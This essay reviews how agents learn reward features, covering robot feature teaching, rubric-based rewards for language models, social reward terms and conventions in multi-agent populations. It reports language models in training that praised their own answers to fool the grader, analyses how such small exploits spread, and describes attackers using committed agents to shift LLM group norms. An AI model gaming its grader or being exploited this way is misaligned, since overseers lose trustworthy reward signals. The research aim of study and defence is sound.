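| Similarity judgement | Which properties a person notices | At most 1.6 bits per answer, and no weight |
| Explanation in words | What matters, and often why | A few seconds, but the robot has to connect the words to its sensors |

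Features are hard to learn from demonstrations because a good demonstration avoids the most informative situations. For example, a person who always carries coffee around a laptop never shows the robot how bad it is to hold the coffee directly above the laptop. A trace, by contrast, starts in that position.

In a similarity judgement, a person looks at three motions and picks the two most alike. Suppose two pass over the laptop at different speeds and the third goes around it. If the person groups the first two together, they probably notice where the arm goes relative to the laptop more than how fast it moves. The answer doesn't depend on whether they mind the arm passing over the laptop. Judgements from many people could therefore help build features that they share, even if they disagree about the weights. But people may judge by properties unrelated to what they want from the robot, so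 some of the resulting features could be useless.

Words and demonstrations complement each other. When a person carries a cup around a laptop, the detour has several possible explanations. If the person adds, "Coffee would ruin the laptop," the agent learns which explanation is right, but not how far away the cup should stay. The demonstration gives at least a rough idea of that distance.

Robotics research from 2026 has moved partly in this direction. In *Rewarding DINO*, for example, the written instruction can indicate what to look for in the camera images. Merker and colleagues' method is closer to the older work because it corrects the weights on a fixed list of features and can't add new ones.

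Of the kinds of teaching in the table, probably only an explanation would convey why people avoid the burial ground. From the others, the robot could learn that people avoid a certain field, but not that the next town's burial ground matters for the same reason.

### Who does the teaching

Learning a feature from a person works only if the person knows what is missing. In the study with novices, the researchers described each feature to participants and showed them a picture of it before asking them to teach it. Bobu and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether people could teach a feature they were only vaguely aware of, as they would have to after correcting a robot. Some features are also too abstract to demonstrate. Someone may feel uncomfortable around a robot without being able to guide its arm from "most uncomfortable" to "least". Features with sharp boundaries are awkward to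 demonstrate too, because they don't weaken gradually toward the edge.

The teacher also depends on what the robot measures. In the experiments with the arm, the network could receive the positions of the joints and objects, or the orientation of the hand. It picked up coincidental patterns when given both, so the researchers trained each feature on one or the other, using a rule of thumb to choose automatically. A feature that depends on both would presumably be harder to teach.

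A newcomer could teach the delivery robot about the burial ground by guiding it from the middle of the field to the edge a few times. But to learn a feature that works in another town, the robot would need traces from several burial grounds and the location of the nearest one as an input. The laptop feature worked in new places because the robot knew where the laptop was and the researchers moved the laptop between traces.

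Even a well-taught feature may fit only the person who taught it. Suppose three residents teach a robot to keep away from people, and end their traces at 1, 2 and 3 metres. The training loss treats the feature as equally weak at all three end points. But 2 metres is the end of the second resident's trace and only partway along the third's, so no feature based on distance alone can fit both. The network will learn a compromise that may suit nobody. Training a separate feature for each person would avoid this but take about ten traces per person. One shared feature with an adjustable distance would need fewer traces.

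A robot also gets feedback mostly from people who are willing to intervene, and some of them may have personal motives. A resident who dislikes delivery robots, for example, could teach one to avoid their street. The 2022 paper suggests that the robot could test whether a new feature explains the person's corrections, or show the person what it has learned. Either check would catch a badly taught feature, but not one that only the teacher cares about.

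To find out whether the group shares the concern, the robot could ask 20 other newcomers to choose between Hill Road and Orchard Lane, which differ only in the new feature. If at least 19 chose Hill Road, that would be very strong evidence that the group does, because it would happen only about once in 50,000 times if people chose at random. If they split evenly, the robot could still use the feature for deliveries to the person who taught it.

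## Criteria that language models write for each task

A person has to guide a robot arm through about ten movements to teach it one feature. A language model can write a criterion, such as "keeps hot liquid away from electronics", in a second for any task that someone describes. If it can write a new criterion whenever a task needs one, agents might no longer need a fixed list of features. Developers already train language models on such criteria, so there is some evidence about how well these criteria work.

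### A checklist as a reward function

In rubric-based reward, a person or a language model writes a rubric, a checklist for one particular prompt with a weight for each item. A second language model, the grader, marks each item as met or not met. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k), where c_j is 1 if the response meets item j and 0 otherwise.

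A rubric is a weighted sum of yes-or-no features that change with every prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes how rubrics make training possible on tasks with no answer key and can also reward good reasoning on tasks that have one.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a training-data company, built rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because correcting acidosis too fast is risky.

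Consider three possible responses. The first meets every item. The second applies the formula and warns about the risks, but then recommends all 780 mEq anyway. The third says only to give about 150 mEq. The weights are the ones the researchers used for each category of item:

| Item | Weight | Complete answer | Recommends 780 | Just says 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
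| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Shows the steps to 780, then the lower dose | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoids giving the full dose without mentioning the risks | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
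| Score | 5.3 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The response that recommends five times the safe dose scores higher than the one that gets the dose right. The dose criterion would be decisive only if its weight exceeded the combined weight of the other six criteria, which is 4.3. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole list of criteria and asking for a single mark out of ten, which lets it treat one error as decisive. This method worked best overall. They describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle.

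### What the writer needs to know

Gunjal and colleagues used these rewards to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on scores that a grader gave without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a generic list used for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise".

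They then trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Grader's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Grader's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a language model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a language model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Access to reference answers seems to have mattered more than which model wrote the rubrics. When six models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the resulting scores ranged only from 31.1% to 34.2%, all below the 35.9% that one of them, o3-mini, achieved with reference answers.

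The choice of items mattered more than their weights. Removing each item's importance label raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. These differences are small, and they may not hold where people disagree more about what a good answer is.

GPT-4o mini graded responses both in training and in the main HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well in both. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is more trustworthy.

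### Adding items during training

A rubric fixed before training can give two responses the same score when one is clearly better. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only item is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two responses mention it, so both get full marks, even though one adds an irrelevant remark about acid.

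Their method, also from Scale AI, looks for such differences during training. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, each with one response from the current model and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into new weighted items. Once duplicates are removed, this adds about eight items to a human-written rubric.

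The researchers trained another small Qwen model with several kinds of checklist. The first two columns below show scores on new prompts, based only on criteria that people wrote. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model picks the response over another model's, and its length-corrected version adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Checklist | Everyday prompts | Science prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | GPQA-Diamond |
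|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, by a language model | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| Fixed, by people | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| By people, plus a generic list | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 36.6 |
| By people, plus items from single responses | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| By people, plus items from pairs during training | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

The extended checklist beat the fixed one on every measure, including the human-written criteria, so the new items did more than teach the model to get high scores from o3-mini.

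Most of the gain on those human criteria seems to come from having more items rather than from updating them as the model changes. Items based on single responses from the untrained model gave 1.9 of the 2.2 points gained on everyday prompts and 1.7 of the 2.3 on science. Comparing pairs during training helped more on the public benchmarks. But the largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 after the length correction, so much of it may come from longer answers.

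Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound on the harm from missing items. If the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, then

error in the training update ≤ S × (sum of the sizes of the unlisted weights),

where S measures how strongly the model's parameters affect its responses. With two unlisted criteria that have weights of 3 and −2, the error is at most 5S. Adding one of them with the right weight lowers the bound. If the writer instead adds an item that nobody cares about, with weight v, the same argument gives a bound that is higher by |v|S. A longer checklist is therefore safer only if the new items reflect what people want, and in this method no person checks them.

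The model that writes the criteria must also base each new one on one of the two responses. This keeps it from inventing criteria, but the list will probably omit any flaw that every response shares.

### Reward models that write their own principles

A reward model can also write the criteria itself before it judges. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tested this at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They first asked two existing models to pick the better response with and without written principles:

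| Model and test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hard chat | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, following instructions | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B, hard chat | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, following instructions | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

A model's own principles clearly helped in only one of the four cases. The filtered principles helped in all four, but the researchers had kept only those that led to the right verdict, which is possible only when that verdict is already known.

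Liu and colleagues trained a model to write better principles for judging responses. It received a reward of +1 when its scores put the known best response first and −1 when they didn't. The trained model averaged 69.9% across several benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that wrote no principles. Sampling 32 sets of principles and adding up the scores raised this to 71.0%, and using another model to discard poor judgements raised it to 72.8%.

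This training rewards principles that reproduce the choices in existing preference data. The model writes new principles for each prompt, but the people who labelled the data set the standard for a good one. A group that took no part in the labelling can't influence that standard, however many principles the model writes.

### Finding the criteria people already used

Researchers can also work in the other direction, starting from people's choices and looking for the criteria behind them. One tool is a sparse autoencoder. A language model first turns each response into a list of numbers x. The autoencoder then learns to rebuild x from a large stock of patterns d₁ to d_n:

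x ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + h_n d_n, with nearly all of the strengths h equal to zero.

Only a few patterns are active in any one text, so a person can often recognise what each one represents. Researchers then look for patterns whose strength predicts which response people chose, and describe those patterns in words.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies this to six widely used datasets. In each, five to ten concepts, such as whether the response has several paragraphs with headers, account for much of the preference signal. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to seven datasets. A small number of features again account for most of what an uninterpretable model can predict, although they also show that people's preferences vary widely.

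People may still care about more than ten things. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the raters' choices can't show how much politeness matters to them. A criterion that matters only in rare cases could also be in the part of the signal that the features don't explain.

The descriptions can be vague too. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) finds patterns inside a reward model and uses GPT-4o to label them. One label covers privacy, respect and responsible communication together. People could agree that all three are good and still disagree about what counts as respectful.

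A related method checks whether any weights on a given list of criteria fit a person's choices. Suppose someone chooses a long, accurate answer over a brief, less accurate one, but later chooses the brief answer from a pair with the same differences in accuracy and length. No weights on those two criteria fit both choices, because the first choice requires accuracy to count for more than brevity and the second requires the reverse. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applies this test to 80 raters, using up to eight comparisons from each. A conflict may be a rater's mistake, but it may also mean that a criterion is missing or that a criterion's importance depends on the context.

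### How open-ended the criteria are

Suppose the delivery robot's operators ask a language model for a checklist for the newcomers' neighbourhood. The checklist might well include "avoids places that residents hold sacred", which the robot's two features can't express. But the map the grader checks shows an ordinary field on Orchard Lane, so the grader marks the item as met for both routes, and they tie again even though the checklist includes the right criterion.

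If a newcomer said "that field is our burial ground", the grader could connect this to the item at once, which would break the tie. This is a big improvement on a robot that needs ten movements to learn a feature. But someone still has to provide the information. If the writer and the grader receive identical text whether or not the field is sacred, their scores can't depend on whether it is. A writer and grader that don't change after training are therefore a fixed feature set, though a very large one.

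A model that writes criteria may already know some local customs from its training data, but that data can be wrong or come mostly from outsiders. For example, a model that knew the Chuuk only from the one account of their admiration for open theft might write a criterion that most of them would reject. Gunjal and colleagues ran experiments in medicine and science, and Rezaei and colleagues in science and everyday requests, so neither group tested knowledge of local norms. Having a reference answer helped even in a field as well documented as medicine, which suggests that asking local people would also help.

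Asking people to state a value may work better than leaving the model to infer it. In the Deep Value Benchmark, models recognised named values but struggled to infer values from choices.

Graders make mistakes even when the criteria are right. Rezaei and colleagues compared several graders with people's judgements on 500 everyday prompts and 500 expert ones. They measured how often a grader gives a higher score to a criterion that a response meets than to one it doesn't. The average was 81% for everyday prompts and 77% for expert ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

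An agent in training can learn to exploit such mistakes. Rezaei and colleagues cite a case in which models began to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the grader to rate the advice as relevant.

Their training method can amplify even a small exploit. Like Gunjal and colleagues, they sample a group of responses to each prompt and reinforce each one according to

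(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose 15 of 16 responses get the same score and the other scores slightly higher by flattering the grader. This formula gives that response a value of √15, or about 3.9, whether the flattery added 0.2 points or 0.002, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gain. A trick that barely affects the score can therefore spread quickly when responses are otherwise tied.

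Adding items during training can help against gaming, since the model that writes them is given the agent's latest responses. Some of the new items in Rezaei and colleagues' experiment targeted gaming, such as an item on avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration". This works only if the writing model detects the gaming, and it may miss some of the same kinds that the grader misses.

### When a model's concepts cover a person's

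Even if a language model never writes a criterion down, its internal numbers may already represent what a person cares about. Lang and Forré define when this is the case. Let f(x) be the person's features for an outcome x, and let m(x) be the model's internal numbers for it. The model's concepts cover the person's if a single matrix T converts one into the other for every possible outcome:

f(x) = T m(x).

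If the person's weights are w, then

w · f(x) = w · T m(x) = (Tᵀw) · m(x).

The person's reward is therefore also a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. An agent could learn those weights directly, without anyone listing the person's features or finding T, so adapting the weights would be enough.

Lang and Forré point to sparse autoencoders, which convert a model's internal numbers into concepts that people recognise, as evidence that such a matrix might exist. This shows that the model represents some human concepts, but not that it represents all of a given person's concepts. Coverage fails for the burial ground if nothing in the model's input indicates that the field is sacred, because m(x) is then the same whether or not the field is sacred, while f(x) differs.

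The agent also has to learn the weights from people who may misunderstand what they are judging. Lang and Forré's first example has no such problem. A girl named Alice rates four stories, and the agent knows which features children care about:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
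| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The ratings of stories 2 and 4 give two equations, which together show that plot has a weight of 2 and moral lessons a weight of −1. The ratings of the other stories then give weights of −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough to find all four weights because the stories vary in enough different ways.

In another of their examples, a person reviews computer code for security flaws but misses the only one. The reviewer believes that none of the code they rated had a flaw, so their ratings are consistent with any weight on flaws, even a positive weight, which could lead an agent to reward insecure code. Adding one piece of code with a flaw that the reviewer does notice solves the problem, even though they still miss the original flaw. But the agent has to know what the reviewer believed about each piece of code.

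The full condition for coverage therefore requires the same matrix to convert the model's version of a person's beliefs into their actual beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a language model to think "like a typical human evaluator", or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they haven't tested it. The approach seems especially risky for a new group, because a typical evaluator would see an ordinary field on Orchard Lane where the newcomers see a burial ground. The agent would then attribute the newcomers' objection to another feature of the route.

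## What an agent needs in order to deal with other agents

So far, the delivery robot's score has depended only on its route. If a second company's robots start using the same pavements, the score will also depend on what those robots do, and the delivery robot may need features that refer to other agents.

### The other's payoff and the gap

The simplest social feature is how well the other agent does. Villin and Dimitrakakis's altruism level is a weight on a feature of this kind, but a single weight can't represent a preference for equal shares. Suppose an agent holds 10 units, another holds 4, and the first can hand over any amount. If the first agent gives the other's payoff a weight of b, each unit it hands over lowers its reward by 1 and raises it by b. It therefore hands over nothing if b is below 1 and everything if b is above 1. No value of b makes 7 each better than every other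 split.

In 1999 two economists, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula that can:

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the agent's own payoff and y is the other's. The number α measures how much the agent dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Suppose an agent has 10 and the other has 4, so it is ahead by 6. If β is 0.3, it values this outcome at 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 8.2, and if β is 0.6, at 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 6.4. Both kinds of agent value an even split at 7, so only the second prefers it. An agent that is ahead prefers to share if its β is above 0.5, because giving away one unit lowers its own payoff by 1 and shrinks the gap by 2. The second agent stops giving at 7 each, since giving more would put it behind.

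Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. With α = 4, someone who is behind would pay a dollar to make the other person lose $1.25. They also assume that β is below 1, so the formula can't explain why Au and Gnau players refused generous offers.

The formula can be rearranged as

U = (1 − β)x + βy when the agent is ahead, and U = (1 + α)x − αy when it is behind.

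The weight on the other's payoff is positive in the first case and negative in the second. The gap is a way of combining two payoffs, so an agent that measures both has the information it needs. The agents in the donation game lacked that information because their reward measured only whether the other agent had anything.

With more than two players, Fehr and Schmidt average the gaps between the agent's payoff and each of the others' payoffs. Gaps between the others don't count. An agent with 6 units is equally content whether the other two have 6 and 0 or 3 and 3, because its own gaps add up to 6 in both cases. A group that minds inequality between third parties would need another feature. The agent also has to know whom to compare itself with. In a laboratory game, that is naturally the other players, but Fehr and Schmidt treat whom people compare themselves with in general as an empirical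 question.

### Agents that dislike inequality

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built this formula into learning agents at DeepMind. The agents earned rewards at different times, so the researchers compared running totals in which each reward counted for less as it got older.

Cleanup and Harvest are games for five players. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply, but a player earns points only by eating apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that the players strip bare never recovers. In both games, a player can give up 1 point to make another player lose 50. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both.

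| Game | All or most agents dislike being ahead | Agents dislike being behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement, with two of the five doing most of the cleaning | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with one such agent in five |

In Cleanup, an agent that eats while others clean earns more than they do and loses points for it. The quickest way to reduce that loss is to clean, which helps apples grow for everyone else. In Harvest, an agent that falls behind the others fines those picking apples too fast, and they learn to slow down, but the fines greatly reduce the group's total reward.

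The new term also made the games easier to learn. Stripping a patch of apples does its damage much later, so an agent struggles to connect the damage to what it did. The gap in rewards between agents appears immediately and serves as an early warning. When Hughes and colleagues delayed this part of the reward, the benefit disappeared. A social feature can therefore help an agent learn, whether or not anyone values equality for its own sake.

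The feature also had side effects. In a simpler game, an agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed the other agent's uneaten apples. Agents that disliked being behind pressed it even though they gained nothing. Selfish agents could exploit agents that disliked being ahead. The agents that disliked being ahead solved Cleanup only when they made up most of the group.

### How the other has behaved

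An agent that considers only how far others are ahead of it treats everyone ahead of it alike. In Harvest, it has as much reason to fine a player who got lucky as one who stripped a patch. It needs a reward feature for past conduct to tell the two apart.

*A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* represents past conduct through an emotional state θ, which is positive for gratitude and negative for resentment. In the simplest version of this idea, the agent's value is its own payoff plus θ times the other's. Suppose it can pay 1 unit to give the other agent 3, or pay 1 unit to take 3 away:

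| Emotional state | Pay 1 to help | Do nothing | Pay 1 to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful, θ = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −2.2 |
| Neutral, θ = 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Resentful, θ = −0.4 | −2.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The same agent will help another agent, harm it or do nothing, depending on how the other has treated it. This behavior is a product of two features, but one of them requires a memory of how the other agent has acted. The agents in the cooking game had no record of earlier help, so they couldn't represent the players who shared more after being helped.

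A record of payoffs may not be enough either. Suppose someone offers you 2 units out of 10. The offer was kind if their only other choice was to offer nothing, but mean if they could have offered 5. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the agent would also have to record what the other person could have done instead. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that intentions matter, but they left intentions out of their formula because the mathematics gets much harder, and an earlier model that included them worked only for games between two people.

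### Learning rules from punishment

Several of the researchers who had built a dislike of inequality into agents later tried letting agents learn a group's rules. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, put eight agents at a time in a field with 24 colours of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of every later berry to 1 point.

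The experiment compared groups of agents under three conditions: no rules, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and that taboo plus one on a harmless berry. An agent that broke a taboo changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent could fire a punishing beam at another. The punisher lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target had broken a taboo, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

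These payoffs explain why enforcement has to come first. Ignoring the poison, a taboo berry is worth eating as long as the chance of punishment is below 4/35, or about 11%. Punishing also takes skill, because it loses points unless more than 4 in 7 hits land on an agent that has broken a taboo. Agents first learned to stop hitting the innocent, then became good at catching offenders, and only then began to avoid the taboo berries.

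Groups without rules never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with one taboo did, and groups with two did better. Late in training, the groups with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries than the groups with one, even though twice as many colours were forbidden. Köster and colleagues think the second taboo, though pointless, gave agents more practice at punishing and complying. Some groups with one taboo also went back to punishing everyone, which didn't happen in the groups with two.

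However, the pointless rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Enforcing the pointless rule may have lowered the total, since every justified punishment takes 20 points from the group, or the agents may have avoided poison in clumsy ways, such as moving more slowly. The advantage also tended to be larger when the field was more crowded or the poison was harder to identify. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) connects the result to human societies, nearly all of which have rules about things like clothing and gestures.

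### What is general and what is local

In the berry game, the agents' reward function contained nothing about taboos. The general feature was losing points when punished, and the local content was which berry colour was taboo. The same agents could have learned a taboo on any other colour with the same reward function.

However, the game's rules set which berries were taboo, marked offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built more of this into the agent. Each agent can observe every punishment in the group, and uses a classifier to learn from them which behaviours the group approves of. It also has a built-in motive to punish as the group does. Norms emerged in groups of these agents, and the researchers studied when those norms benefited the group.

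Some evidence suggests that people learn norms in a similarly general way. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) reviews studies in which people rated faces or music and then learned whether others agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, much as food or money does. The claim that approval could be the source of all an agent's other values goes well beyond this evidence.

The other social features have local content too:

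| General feature | What the agent has to observe | What it has to learn in each group |
|---|---|---|
| The other's payoff | How well others are doing | Whose payoff counts, and what they value |
| The gap | Its own payoff and theirs | Whom to compare itself with |
| Past conduct | What others did and could have done | What counts as a favour or an injury |
| Punishment | Reactions to its own acts and to others' | Which acts people punish, and how |

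The last entry includes how a group punishes because groups differ in this too. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) calls the rules for enforcing norms "metanorms" and notes that they vary substantially between societies. A robot that learned in one town to report people who break norms could upset people in another.

A general reward feature for disapproval would help the delivery robot a lot. If newcomers shouted whenever it crossed the field on Orchard Lane, it would have a reason to stop crossing it. But it would still need an input, such as its position, to predict when they would shout.

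Punishment is also ambiguous, because a shout could be about the field, the noise or the time of day. *Punish and Voice* (2013), an experiment with people, found that punishment increased cooperation when it came with a message about the norm. An explanation would probably help a robot for the same reason, since it can rule out most of the other causes at once.

### Conventions

Some of what an agent has to learn about others doesn't involve values. When two robots meet on a narrow pavement, they can both keep left or both keep right. Either works equally well for both, but each has to know what the other will do. An arbitrary solution to a recurring problem like this is usually called a convention. An agent that meets a partner with a different convention has to learn that convention, but its reward function can stay the same.

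*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) separates knowledge of conventions from knowledge of the task. In its simplest game, two players each choose one of four levers, and both score a point if they choose the same good one. Only lever 1 is good in situation A, but levers 2 and 4 are both good in situation B, so the players need a convention to choose between them.

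The agent has one network for the task and another for each partner. The probability that it chooses lever a with partner i is

π_i(a) = (task network's value for a) × (partner network's value for a) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In situation B, suppose the task network gives levers 2 and 4 a value of 0.5 each, and the network for a partner who usually chooses lever 2 gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The products are 0.20 and 0.05, so the agent chooses lever 2 with a probability of 80%. In situation A, the task network puts everything on lever 1, so the agent gets it right even with a stranger.

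Training pushes the task network towards the average of what the agent does with all its partners. An action that works with every partner is probably part of the task, but if the best action varies from partner to partner, it is probably a convention. For a new partner, the agent keeps the task network and starts a new partner network. This method generally adapted to new partners, most of them programs, better than the alternatives did in the lever game, a block-placing game and a small version of the card game Hanabi.

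The researchers also tested whether people carry conventions from one task to another. They asked 23 pairs to play the lever game five times and then gave them a new version, which had two situations with two good levers each. The pairs had already met one of these situations in the old version, and they did much better on their first try in that one, so they seem to have kept their convention.

The method relies on training partners who differ. If they all keep right, the agent can't tell that keeping right is a habit rather than part of the task. Shih and colleagues also assume that new partners come from the same population as the old ones, and this assumption fails when an agent meets a new group.

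### Tests with unfamiliar partners

DeepMind's Melting Pot benchmark was an early attempt to test agents on partners they hadn't trained with. It keeps the rules of a game separate from the population of players, so researchers can change one without the other. The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports the results.

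Contestants wrote code around a language model, and the resulting agents played in five kinds of story:

- friends choosing a pub
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show playing games of trust

The final test used 14 scenarios that the contestants hadn't seen. In some of them, copies of the agent made up most of the group and a few outsiders joined. In others, the agent was the visitor and had to fit in with everyone else. The visitor scenarios are closer to what a robot would face in a new neighbourhood.

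The agents from 25 teams averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline that the organisers called the rational agent. Expected scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

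These numbers are probably a poor guide to the best agents of 2026. Every team had to use Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which was a small model even in 2024 and sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several contestants also said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had fitted the agents too closely to those scenarios.

The failures aren't evidence of a missing reward feature either. Smith and colleagues mention agents that lost track of their goals, made selfish choices or behaved in ways their code wasn't meant to produce. An agent with these problems could have every social feature in the table above and still fail to persuade its friends to go to the same pub.

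### Conventions among language models

Language models can also form conventions with each other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random and asked each to pick a letter from a list of ten. Each agent gained 100 points if the two letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five rounds, but nobody told them they belonged to a larger group.

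Populations of 24 agents settled on one letter with all four models the researchers tried, and with three of the models they did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, at a similar speed.

The letter they settled on was often predictable, even when individual agents had no preference. With Llama 3.1 and a choice between Q and M, agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first round and 48.7% in their second, both consistent with chance. By the third round, they picked it 56.3% of the time. The model responds differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that played M while its partner played Q, then played Q while its partner played M, went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. The small preference for M grows as agents copy what worked, until everyone uses M.

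The researchers then added committed agents, which always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. In earlier experiments with people, it took about 25% of the population. With language models, it took between 2% and 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest figure came from a population of 48, where one committed agent was enough. In one case, the population abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

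### When agents learn mainly from one another

A shared convention among robots is often useful. Whether delivery robots keep left or right makes little difference to people, as long as the robots don't collide. The agents' conventions become a problem when they affect people who had no part in forming them.

Suppose a town has 50 robots that learn from each other's reactions which behaviour is acceptable. Each crosses the burial ground ten times a day. The newcomers see five of the 500 crossings and object to them, while no robot objects to any. A classifier that counts reactions would put disapproval at 1% and treat the crossing as normal, because the robots' silence outweighs the newcomers' objections. The robots would do better if they recorded who reacted and counted people's reactions separately, but a designer would have to include this social feature.

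Agents may also enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one. In the berry game, the agents could not tell the useful taboo from the pointless one by what they experienced in the short run. They avoided the poison only because the researchers had put the right berry on the list. If agents made up the list themselves, they could punish something harmless or even helpful, and newcomers would learn to do the same.

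Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers also need to test alignment in groups, because agents that looked unbiased individually became biased together. They also warn that an attacker could use a few committed agents to change a group's norms. With the most easily swayed model, the attacker might need to control only one agent in 48.

All of this extrapolates from simple games. The letters carried no moral meaning, every population consisted of copies of one model, and no people took part. Real agents will come from several companies and have more reasons to disagree, which could make agreement slower or a takeover harder. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying mixed groups of people and language models next. Researchers could also reverse visitor scenarios like those in Concordia by having agents that have already formed conventions join a community of people who follow different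 ones.

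## Whether a few fixed social drives could be enough

The best argument for a fixed set of reward features comes from human children. Two babies from opposite sides of the world probably start life with much the same likes and dislikes. If they swapped families, each would grow up with roughly the values of the people who raised it, without anyone adding to its inborn rewards. An agent might also need only a short fixed list, as long as it included the right social drives, such as a liking for approval.

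Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. People have an inborn reward system that is much the same everywhere and changes little during their lives.
2. They still acquire the values of whatever culture raises them.
3. They do so largely because some of their inborn rewards are social.
4. So a fixed list of rewards is enough for a learner to acquire new values, if it includes the right social ones.
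5. An artificial agent could have such rewards and learn from them in a similar way.

The second step is hardly in doubt. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) notes that spicy food is painful to people in some places, while people in others find food tasteless without spice, and that evolution couldn't easily have anticipated every ritual a culture might invent. The first, third and fifth steps need more support.

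### Inborn rewards and learned values

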